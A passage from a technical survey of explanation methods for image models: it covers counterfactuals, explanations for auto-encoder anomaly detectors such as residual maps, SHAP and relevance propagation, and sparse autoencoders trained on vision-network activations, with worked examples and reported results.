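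Better image generators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) uses an auto-encoder whose decoder is a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. Such decoders can produce sharper images than a plain auto-encoder. But sharp detail may come from the decoder's training rather than from the patient's scan, and it is harder to recognise as an artefact than blur is.

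The classifier and the generator can also share a representation. *Clarity* (2022) trains classifiers on the code of a VAE, and argues that their gradients are more likely to produce good counterfactual images than those of a classifier trained on pixels. *Mediffusion* (2024) uses a single diffusion model both to classify medical images and to generate the counterfactuals. Both methods, like multipath attribution, require building a new classifier, and the explanation does not carry over to one that a hospital already uses.

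*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026), by contrast, generates counterfactuals without using a classifier, so the same counterfactual can be used with any classifier. It edits medical images with StyleGAN, an image generator, in about 0.25 seconds per image, and reports better image quality than earlier methods on three datasets. But if an edit changes both the heart and the lungs and the prediction flips, the image alone does not show which change the classifier responded to. Finding out would require making each change separately and running the classifier on the results.

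## Explaining why an auto-encoder flags an image as abnormal

In anomaly detection, the decision comes from the auto-encoder, without a separate classifier. The auto-encoder is trained only on normal images, such as photographs of intact products or scans of healthy brains, because defects are rare and take many forms. The detector flags an image if the auto-encoder reconstructs it badly or if the image's code is unusual. An explanation should identify what in the image led to the flag, which is not always the defect.

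The usual anomaly score $S(x)$ is the image's reconstruction error, the same sum of squared differences used as the training loss. An auto-encoder trained on intact bottles has learned nothing about cracks, so a cracked bottle should have a larger error. This fails if the bottleneck is so wide that the auto-encoder copies cracks too. A high error means only that an image is unusual. One image that Ting examines with the galaxy auto-encoder has a small galaxy on a bright, smooth background, and whether such an image is of scientific interest depends on the application. The error also has no natural cut-off between normal and abnormal, which makes the scores hard to calibrate, as *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out.

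### Residual maps

The residual map shows the individual terms of the reconstruction error, $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, or sometimes the absolute differences. It needs no gradients and no extra runs of the network. It is also complete, since the squared differences add up to the score.

The method works for any data that can be displayed as an image. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies it to sounds inside electric cars, drawn as spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. It marks pixels whose error lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. The resulting maps clearly highlight whining and wind noise, but nothing distinctive for a modulation fault, which the auto-encoder has trouble telling apart from healthy sounds.

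Even when the detector correctly flags an image, its residual map can highlight areas away from the defect. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained auto-encoders on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials with annotated defects. For bottles, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a random defective bottle had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random intact one. But for one bottle with a large contamination at the centre, the map highlighted fine details on the outer part. They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's gestures.

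To measure the effect, they take the AUROC and subtract the cosine similarity between the map and the annotated defect. The result for bottles was 0.69, so the similarity was only about 0.26. But a low similarity does not always mean that the detector used the wrong features, because a map that traced only the outline of a defect would also score poorly.

Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that, in the bottle example, the auto-encoder could reproduce the contamination more easily than some harmless patterns near the edge. However, if those patterns are hard to reproduce on every bottle, they also raise the scores of intact bottles and cannot explain why this one was flagged. Suppose the outer part has an error of 0.12 on the contaminated bottle and 0.10 on the average intact bottle, while the centre has 0.06 and 0.01. In the residual map, the outer part has the larger error. Subtracting the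 averages for intact bottles leaves 0.02 for the outer part and 0.05 for the centre, so most of the increase comes from the contamination in the centre. The values in the corrected map add up to the difference between the bottle's score and the average score of intact bottles. This correction requires the objects to be in the same position in every image.

### Errors away from their cause

The contamination may also have made the reconstruction of the outer part worse. Every reconstructed pixel depends on the shared code, and any input pixel can change that code, so a defect in one place can cause an error elsewhere.

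In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) constructed auto-encoders by hand in which this happens. In a simplified version with three pixels, all normal images satisfy $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$. Two latent units can reconstruct such images perfectly in several ways. Changing the third pixel of the normal image (0.35, 0.24, 0.59) to 0.90 makes it violate this equation.

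| What the auto-encoder does | Reconstruction | Location of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$, adds them to get $x_3$ | (0.35, 0.24, 0.59) | Pixel 3 |
| Keeps $x_1$ and $x_3$, subtracts to get $x_2$ | (0.35, 0.55, 0.90) | Pixel 2 |
| Keeps $x_2$ and $x_3$, subtracts to get $x_1$ | (0.66, 0.24, 0.90) | Pixel 1 |
| Principal component analysis | (0.45, 0.34, 0.80) | All three equally |

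The residual map identifies the altered pixel only in the first row. Yet the first three auto-encoders give every image the same score, $S(x) = (x_3 - x_1 - x_2)^2$. Its gradient for the altered image is (−0.62, −0.62, 0.62), so the score is equally sensitive to all three pixels. An attribution method that depends only on the score as a function of the input therefore gives the same map for all three, although their residual maps are completely different.

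It is impossible to tell from the image alone which pixel changed, because the same values would result if the first pixel had fallen from 0.66 to 0.35. The relationship between the three pixels is abnormal, and a map that highlights only one of them does not show this. Real images give more clues, because a scratch or stain usually changes a connected region.

### Shapley values for the worst-reconstructed features

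Antwarg and colleagues therefore look for the inputs that led to each large error. Their method sorts the features by reconstruction error and selects those with the largest errors until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 80%. For each selected feature $i$, it treats the reconstructed value $\hat{x}_i$ as the target function and uses Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, to estimate how much the other inputs contributed to it.

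The signs separate inputs that increased the error from inputs that reduced it. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old man has a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The scaled amount is 1, but the auto-encoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The man's age, his lack of other illnesses and a previous prescription five days earlier all lower the reconstructed amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A recent car accident raises it and so offsets the anomaly. A residual map would show that the amount is unusual, but not that it is unusual for a young, healthy patient.

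For the hand-built auto-encoders, the expected explanation is the badly reconstructed feature and the inputs that determined it. In the three-pixel version, this is all three pixels in each of the first three rows. The method found the expected features for all but seven of 5,000 altered records. It found them for those seven too once the researchers enlarged the background set, the sample of records from which Kernel SHAP takes replacement values.

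The evidence from real data is weaker. Antwarg and colleagues replaced the features in an explanation with their average values and measured how far the anomaly score fell. For credit card transactions, the average score was 0.0252. Replacing only the worst-reconstructed feature lowered it to 0.0197. Also replacing the inputs that SHAP selected lowered it to 0.0173, compared with 0.0181 for random inputs. Most of the reduction therefore came from the feature that a residual explanation would also have identified. In a user study, experts at a car manufacturer reviewed 114 suspicious warranty claims with the explanations. The four experts interviewed found the explanations helpful, particularly for complicated claims, but the study had no comparison group without explanations.

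The researchers also tried using the total error as the target function. The inputs with the highest Shapley values were usually the features with the highest errors, so errors far from their cause may have been uncommon in their data. They preferred separate explanations because these show how features are connected. All their experiments used tabular data. A greyscale image of 128 × 128 pixels has 16,384 reconstructed values, each a possible target, so the method would need to use larger regions instead of pixels to be practical.

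### Relevance propagation from the error to the image

Relevance propagation can trace all the errors back to the image in a single backward pass. Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, supply the missing first step, a rule for the reconstruction loss. The difficulty is that the loss depends on the image twice, once as the network's input and once as the picture with which the reconstruction is compared. They treat the comparison picture as a constant. With $m$ pixels and a mean squared error, each output pixel then receives

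$$R_i = \frac{1}{m} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

This is the residual map, apart from the factor $1/m$. The usual rules then propagate the relevance back through the decoder and encoder to the input, so the final map shows which pixels contributed to the badly reconstructed outputs.

In the second row of the three-pixel example, the error is at pixel 2, whose reconstructed value is $x_3 - x_1$. If relevance follows only positive contributions, as it does in most of the layers Kobayashi and colleagues use, all the relevance goes to pixel 3, the altered one. In the first row, however, the error is at pixel 3, whose reconstructed value is $x_1 + x_2$. Pixel 1 receives 59% of the relevance, pixel 2 receives 41%, and pixel 3 receives nothing, because it influences the score only through the comparison, which the rule holds constant. It therefore makes sense to look at the residual and relevance maps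 together.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on logs of database commands with 21 features per entry. They changed one feature of a normal entry until the anomaly score was high, then checked whether each explanation ranked that feature near the top. Residuals worked well when the new value was zero or random, but poorly when the researchers chose a value that gave the altered feature a small error and the other features large ones. SHAP and relevance propagation succeeded in all three cases, and relevance propagation was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than SHAP. The test confirms that residuals can miss the cause, but it does not measure how often this happens with natural anomalies.

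For images, they measured how well the maps located defects in MVTec AD. The table gives the average precision for the versions based on absolute errors. Average precision is high if the top-ranked pixels belong to the defect.

| Defect | Residual map | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced transistor | 0.494 | 0.888 |
| Contaminated bottle | 0.148 | 0.369 |
| Cracked hazelnut | 0.478 | 0.317 |
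| Hazelnut with a hole | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| Transistor with a bent lead | 0.104 | 0.027 |
| Average of all ten defects | 0.298 | 0.328 |

Relevance propagation has the better average only because of one defect, the misplaced transistor. Without it, residual maps average about 0.28 and relevance propagation about 0.26. With this defect, the whole component is in the wrong place, so a map that favours the object over the background may do well regardless of how the auto-encoder arrived at its error.

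The improvement for contaminated bottles would fit the idea that the contamination disturbs the reconstruction elsewhere. A more direct test would be to replace the contaminated area with the same area from an intact bottle and encode the image again. If the error near the edge disappeared, the contamination must have caused it.

Kobayashi and colleagues object that average precision does not always reflect the quality of an explanation. On the hazelnuts, relevance propagation highlighted areas next to the damage, which counted as mistakes. The residual maps highlighted irrelevant borders, but fewer pixels overall. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the defects on which their method scored higher.

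### Gradient attention from the code

The methods so far explain the reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues explain the code instead, on the assumption that an abnormal image has unusual latent values. They add up the means of all the latent units of a VAE,

$$s(x) = \sum_j \mu_j(x)$$

and use this sum as the target function for Grad-CAM, as they did with single units. If the VAE has learned only the digit 1, for example, the map of a 7 highlights its horizontal bar.

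The sum is a questionable measure of abnormality. In a VAE, the means of normal images lie around zero, so an image with means of +2 and −2 is unusual in both units, yet its sum is zero. The gradient can cancel too. Suppose that

$$\mu_1 = x_1 + 2x_3, \qquad \mu_2 = x_2 - 2x_3$$

and that a defect makes the third pixel bright, giving the image (0, 0, 1) and the means (2, −2). The sum is $x_1 + x_2$, so the gradient for the defective pixel is zero. In an equivalent VAE whose second unit has the opposite sign, however, the sum is $x_1 - x_2 + 4x_3$, and the defective pixel has the largest gradient.

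Summing the squared means avoids both problems. The sum is 8 for this image, with gradient (4, −4, 16) regardless of the second unit's sign. Squared means are also part of the VAE's Kullback–Leibler penalty.

Liu and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the image's code with the distribution of normal codes. They would sample a code from a Gaussian centred on the difference between the two means, then differentiate it. The mean of the normal codes is a constant and disappears from the gradient, so the comparison changes little apart from adding noise. However, their formula subtracts the image's mean from the mean of the normal codes, which reverses all the signs and so changes which values remain after ReLU.

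Despite these problems, the maps often located anomalies well. Liu and colleagues tested them on videos of a pedestrian walkway, where the anomalies were cars, bicycles and wheelchairs. The pixel-level AUROC was 0.86 for the VAE's residual map and 0.89, 0.92 or 0.91 for gradient attention, depending on the layer. Results on MVTec AD were mixed. The table compares gradient attention with the residual maps of two auto-encoders, one trained on squared error and one on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

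| Category | Gradient attention | Residual, squared error | Residual, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leather | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Tile | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Hazelnut | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Bottle | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Zipper | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Capsule | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The residual results come from an earlier benchmark with different networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the map. The AUROC can also be high when a map locates a small defect poorly. If an image has 100 defective and 9,900 normal pixels, and the map ranks 500 normal pixels above the entire defect, the AUROC is still about 0.95, but marking the whole defect also means marking those 500 normal pixels. On screws, gradient attention had a slightly higher AUROC than the squared-error residual (0.97 against 0.96), but its best overlap with the annotated defects was half as large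 (0.17 against 0.34).

### What the gradients contribute

Researchers have disagreed about where attention should fall. Liu and colleagues expected it to be high on anomalies. Venkataramanan and colleagues, who introduced a method called CAVGA in 2020, assumed that a VAE attends to the normal patterns it has learned, so they looked for anomalies where attention was low. Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022), in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, examined this contradiction on brain scans by comparing gradient attention with a plain average of the feature maps:

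$$a = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k$$

In a VAE trained on normal scans, the two had a correlation of 0.98. The gradients acted mainly as a scaling factor, which happens when all the feature maps receive similar weights. In the small encoder with two feature maps above, the weights were 0.5 and −0.3, so the gradients did more than scale the map. Had both weights been 0.5, the map would have been half the sum of the feature maps.

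Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a VAE differs from a classifier in this respect because it has no specific task for which it could discard information. If that is right, gradient attention reveals little about how the encoder computes the code. Replacing every later layer would not change a plain activation map, and randomised-weight tests check directly whether a map depends on those layers. The finding may not apply to every VAE, because the researchers studied brain scans and took their attention maps from the encoder's first block, whose features are still close to the pixels. Gradients might matter more in deeper layers.

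Since the gradients added so little, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues removed them and trained the VAE to spread its activations evenly over normal brain tissue. A softmax converts the average activations into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and training rewards a high entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For four pixels, equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. When activations are nearly even on healthy tissue, a lesion that activates the filters more strongly stands out. The researchers used average precision over pixels to compare this constrained activation map with other methods on brain tumours in MRI scans and bleeding in CT scans.

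| Method | Tumours | Bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| CAVGA, low attention as anomaly | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| VAE residual map | 0.273 | 0.167 |
| Gradient attention | 0.312 | 0.157 |
| Thresholding equalised brightness | 0.725 | 0.313 |
| Constrained activation map | 0.850 | 0.420 |

Gradient attention was slightly better than the residual map on tumours and slightly worse on bleeding. The version tested combined separate maps of the units, so this comparison does not directly test the summed means. F-anoGAN, the best method based on residuals, reached 0.511 on tumours. The tumour test used ten slices from the middle of the brain for each of 32 patients.

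Thresholding equalised brightness, which uses no neural network, spreads the grey values of a scan over the available range and marks the brightest pixels. This works because these lesions tend to be bright. It found tumours far better than the VAE's residual map, but it cannot explain why the VAE flagged a scan. The residual map shows exactly which pixels made up the VAE's reconstruction error, even though it found tumours poorly. A map's accuracy in finding defects is therefore weak evidence that it explains the detector.

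Brightness may also explain where the attention fell. Bright tissue can produce strong activations in an early layer whether or not it is abnormal. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has trouble with lesions that are not bright. Their results support Liu and colleagues' assumption for these scans, but a dark defect could well have the opposite effect.

### How current detectors explain their decisions

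Many current detectors still compare an image with a reconstruction, but are designed to produce a more convincing normal version. Restoration methods alter the image until it fits the distribution of normal images. Diffusion models add some noise to the image and then remove it, ideally along with the defect. The difference between the original and the restored image again serves as the explanation, but it also includes any healthy detail that the restoration changed.

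PatchCore, a widely used detector, needs no reconstruction. It runs normal images through a pretrained network and stores the features of many small patches. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the most similar stored patch, and the largest distance is the anomaly score:

$$S(x) = \max_k \min_j \| h_k(x) - u_j \|$$

Here $h_k(x)$ denotes the features of patch $k$, and $u_j$ is a stored patch. The distances form a map without extra computation. Because the features come from the middle of a convolutional network, they also depend on pixels around the patch. The cause of a high distance can therefore lie outside the patch, but only nearby, whereas with an auto-encoder's shared code it can lie anywhere in the image.

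A map can highlight the right place without showing what the detector relies on. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares images with their nearest normal neighbours pixel by pixel. Its maps mostly highlighted the true defects in MVTec AD, and to a lesser extent the background. To find out what the background contributed, they converted the image into frequencies and back before it entered the detector. This leaves the score unchanged but lets relevance propagation assign shares of it to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the unexplained part came from high frequencies, which represent very fine detail.

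If the frequency explanation is right, switching to a resizing algorithm that improves the images but smooths fine detail should weaken the detector. After the switch, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of defects found, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. PatchCore's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a layer that blurs the input raised the scores under the new resizing to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. The explanation thus led to a correct prediction and a repair, which is stronger evidence for it than overlap with annotated defects.

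Some anomalies, such as a missing label, have no single location. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) combines several detectors, scales their scores so that 1 marks the upper limit of normal, and keeps only the excess over 1. The largest excess determines whether the explanation reports a logical fault, such as a wrong number of parts, or a structural one, such as a scratch. The explanation gives the observed and normal counts for a logical fault, for instance "label: 0 vs. 2", and a map of patch distances for a structural one. Both come from the scores used for detection, so no separate model has to approximate the detector's decision. However, the observed count may be wrong because the component that finds the labels failed, and the explanation does not show why it failed.

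Neither a count nor a distance map describes the features that PatchCore uses to compute its distances. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on these features to divide them into interpretable units. The original detector had an average AUROC of 0.872 across 40 categories. The detector scored 0.837 when it used only the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the features, and 0.870 when it used only the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The units therefore leave out information that is almost enough on its own to match the original detector, so an explanation based only on the units may omit features that the detector needs.

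## Sparse autoencoders trained on a vision network's activations

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to explain another network, rather than explaining the auto-encoder itself. They freeze a trained vision network, record the activations of one layer for many images, and train the SAE to reproduce them. Ideally, each latent unit of the SAE then stands for something a person can name, such as landing gear or blue feathers. An explanation can then include both which region mattered and what the network detected there.

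### A wide code with few active units

The original activations are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE spreads them over many more latent units than there are activations but lets only a few units be active at once. The reason, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a whole dataset covers many concepts but a single image or sentence contains only a few. Sparsity, instead of a narrow layer, keeps the auto-encoder from simply copying its input.

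Let $h$ be the list of activations at one position in the image. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

The SAE learns the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, and a direction $d_k$ for each unit. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its unit's value. The loss adds a penalty on these values to the reconstruction error:

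$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), the offsets are zero, and three units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both reconstruct $h$ perfectly, but the first has a penalty of $7\lambda$ and the second $5\lambda$, so training favours the code with one active unit. An ordinary auto-encoder has no such penalty, so its training does not favour a code over a rotated version of it.

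The penalty also makes active units too small. With only the third unit active, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$ rather than at 5. The top-k variant avoids this by training on the reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs better than the standard version with the same number of active units.

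In both versions, some units can stop activating during training and never recover. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of units died this way without countermeasures. With a better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss that gives dead units something to reconstruct, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million units.

### From an image to a tested explanation

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) explains how a classifier based on CLIP recognises a blue jay. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, which divides the photograph into patches and computes an embedding for each. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 units on patch embeddings from layer 11.

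The software runs the photograph through CLIP and passes each patch's embedding through the SAE to get the active units for that patch. Colouring the patches by one unit's value shows where in the image that unit is active. The user then selects some patches, for example on the wing. The software adds up each unit's values over the selected patches, picks the units with the largest totals, and searches a large collection for the images that activate those units most strongly. For the wing, these images showed blue feathers.

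At this stage, "blue feathers" is only a hypothesis about the unit, and the classifier may not even use it. To test this, the researchers change the unit's value from $z_k$ to $z'_k$ and run the rest of the network. Simply passing on the SAE's reconstruction would also alter everything the SAE fails to reproduce, so they add the reconstruction error back:

$$h' = \hat{h}' + (h - \hat{h}) = h + (z'_k - z_k)\, d_k$$

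Only the contribution of unit $k$ changes. Suppressing the "blue feathers" unit changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, suppressing a "sand" unit caused a linear layer that labels each patch to classify the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water". The labels of the other patches stayed largely the same.

These examples show that the procedure can work, but not how often. Stevens and colleagues do not give a success rate across many units, and they acknowledge that finding units worth manipulating still takes manual exploration.

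Adding the error back preserves the original prediction but leaves the error unexplained, and the error can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, the model performed like one trained with 10% of the computation. The error may also contain part of a concept. Switching off the concept's unit then removes only the rest, so a weak effect does not prove that the network ignores the concept.

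### An aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compares switching units off with blurring the regions where they are active. Sharma further trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier, on photographs of 70 aircraft families, and it identifies 92.2% of test photographs correctly. Its last feature maps form a 7 × 7 grid with 768 activations at each position, so the SAE receives 49 lists of 768 numbers for each photograph. The SAE has 8,192 units and reproduces 99.8% of the variance in the test activations.

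Sharma ranked the units by their average value on the 50 test patches where each unit's value was highest. From the top 100, Sharma selected eight that were easy to interpret and covered different parts of an aircraft. One responds mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to the windows of business jets, and another to rear landing gear.

The units' names are approximate. The landing gear unit also responds to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches come from Boeing 737s, so "Boeing 737" would fit the examples about as well. Two more of the eight units each have strongest patches that all come from a single aircraft family.

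Sharma then tested each unit on the photographs containing its 50 strongest patches. The table gives averages over the eight units. The logit is the classifier's score for the correct family before conversion to a probability.

| Change | Fall in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the unit's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the strongest | 4.503 | 22.0% |
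| Blur 3 × 3 patches around a random one | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switch the unit off at its strongest patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Switch the unit off everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

The regions clearly affect the classifier's output, but a random patch may contain only sky or runway, so the difference between the rows may partly reflect the difference between aircraft and background. Random patches on the aircraft would have been a stricter comparison.

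Switching off the units had very little effect. The effects of blurring and switching off differed most for the unit for flap track fairings, the covers under a wing that enclose the flap mechanism. Blurring the 3 × 3 patches around it changed 54% of predictions, the most of any unit, but switching it off everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.012, the least of any. Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over several units and positions, and suggests switching off groups of related units.

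Some of the weakness follows from the network's design. The classifier averages the activations over all 49 positions, so if $v$ is its list of weights for the correct family, switching off unit $k$ at position $p$ lowers the logit by roughly

$$\frac{1}{49}\, z_{p,k}\, (v \cdot d_k)$$

The same formula suggests that the units are less local than their strongest patches imply. Switching a unit off everywhere had 14 times the effect of switching it off only at its strongest patch. No other position can contribute more than the strongest one, so the units must have been active at about 14 or more of the 49 positions on average.

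The SAE may therefore not be very sparse. Sharma reports how well it reconstructs activations but not how many units are active per patch. If hundreds are active, removing one would change little. The experiment's control, switching off a random unit, does not help much either, because a random unit in a sparse code is usually off already. The study is good evidence that the SAE can find regions that matter, but not that the named units are why they matter.

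### Where a unit is active and what activates it

In the aircraft classifier, blurring a unit's strongest patch lowered the unit's value by 0.31, while blurring the 3 × 3 patches around that patch lowered the value by 1.58. Much of what activated the unit was therefore outside the patch where it was active. In a vision transformer, which mixes information from all patches, the cause can be anywhere in the image.

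Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, address this by using the unit's value at its strongest patch as the target function of an attribution method. One CLIP unit, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They say the unit responds only when such pills appear together with a frowning face.

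In an insertion test that started from a blank image, the unit's activation recovered faster when the researchers added patches in order of attribution than in order of the unit's own activations. A form of relevance propagation adapted to transformers worked best. The researchers also inspected 100 units per layer for ones whose active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. These were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% at layer 22. The researchers judged this by eye and acknowledge that it is subjective.

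Some units are active everywhere except on the object. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found these "Elsewhere" units in a 32,000-unit SAE for DINOv2, in which eight units are active per patch. The classifier uses them to identify the object. Overlaying one such unit's activations on the image highlights the background, so a viewer might conclude that the classifier relies on the scenery, although the unit marks where the object is not.

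Transformers often also have a class token, an extra embedding that summarises the whole image, and its units have no position at all. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, trace such a unit back to the units of the patches. If $y$ is the value of the class token's unit, the importance of patch unit $k$ is

$$\sum_p \Big| z_{p,k} \Big( \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_p} \cdot d_k \Big) \Big|$$

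A patch unit scores highly if it is active and its direction affects $y$. The sum covers only the patches with the largest gradients. In one case, the most important patch units for a class token unit represented different properties, such as colour, shape and the presence of an object.

### Finding the right name for a unit

The examples that activate a unit most strongly usually have several things in common, so it is hard to tell which of them the unit responds to. Showing whole images makes this harder in early layers, where a unit may be active on a single patch, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the strongest patches instead. A single patch can still be ambiguous, since a patch of a bird's tail, for example, has a colour, a shape and a pose.

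Gu and colleagues separate these properties by changing the unit's activation and turning the result into an image, using a decoder trained to reconstruct pictures from embeddings. Like Stevens and colleagues, they add only the change in the unit's contribution to the original embeddings. One unit seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but its examples could also be explained by the tail's pose or by birds in flight. Increasing the unit's activation turned the tail white, which suggests that the unit responds to colour.

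They tested whether such pictures help on 1,000 units per dataset and encoder. For each unit, GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, saw some evidence about the unit and guessed which of two new photographs activated it more. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the encoder DINOv3. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Evidence about the unit | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
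|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest examples and edited images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The same language model wrote the descriptions after seeing the strongest examples, yet its descriptions were less useful than those examples for every dataset and encoder. A short name for a unit evidently loses information that the examples contain. Adding images with low activation helped much more than adding edited images, and it requires no decoder. Adding edited images to the strongest examples and low-activation images together still improved results in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder.

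The visible change in an edited image is poor evidence of what a unit means if the unit itself did not move in the intended direction. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the edited images through the encoder again, and found that the patch unit had moved as intended in only 64.4% of cases. For class token units, which they changed through many patch units at once, the figure was 87.0%.

If a unit really has several meanings, better examples will reveal the problem but not solve it. An SAE may also not be the best tool for a concept known in advance. Peng and colleagues review a comparison on 113 text classification tasks, in which classifiers using SAE units did not outperform classifiers using the language model's own activations. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. By this argument, a concept vector from labelled examples would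 test more directly whether a classifier uses landing gear, and an SAE would be more useful for finding out what else it uses.

### Units that change between training runs

A more basic problem is that training the same SAE twice can produce different units. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measure this by pairing the $n$ units of one run with those of another so that their directions agree as well as possible:

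$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

All directions have length 1, so the score is the average cosine similarity of the pairs. For top-k SAEs trained on DINOv2, it was only 0.542. The researchers interpret this to mean that about half of the concepts reappeared and the rest were new. However, the same average could arise if every unit had a moderately similar partner. Either way, two explanations of the same network's prediction for the same photograph could list different units.

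To make directions more stable, the archetypal SAE requires each to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. In practice, it averages the centres of clusters of activations. This raised stability to 0.927 with almost the same reconstruction quality.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that all archetypal runs start from the same cluster centres, so their directions are identical before training begins. Ordinary SAEs start from random directions. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, they gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point. The table shows the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between paired units for DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs.

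| SAE | Distance between runs | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable, so the archetypal constraint was not needed and may have reduced stability. In a separate experiment on a language model, where both types started from random directions, the distance fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of photographs and one set of training settings, so the constraint may help elsewhere, but the original comparison is not evidence that it does.

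A shared starting point is useful because it lets different groups work with similar units. But the units agree partly because of that starting point, so their agreement is weak evidence that they reflect the network's own structure. Repeating an explanation with an SAE trained from a different random start is a better test.

Local explanations depend on which units are active for one image, so comparing directions is also not enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the codes are often unstable even where the directions seem fairly stable, and it calls an SAE identifiable only if both agree.

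### Curved structure and bilinear autoencoders

SAEs are built on the assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction, but some properties vary continuously. Suppose a network represents the angle $\theta$ of an object as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, a point on a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent such a structure in two ways. A small group of units can span the plane that contains the circle, or many units can each cover a piece of the circle.

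In the second case, if a unit is active whenever its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the point, it covers about 52 degrees, so the whole circle needs seven units. Turning the object slightly can then replace one active unit with another, and an explanation would list a different concept although only the angle changed. Different training runs may also divide the circle in different places.

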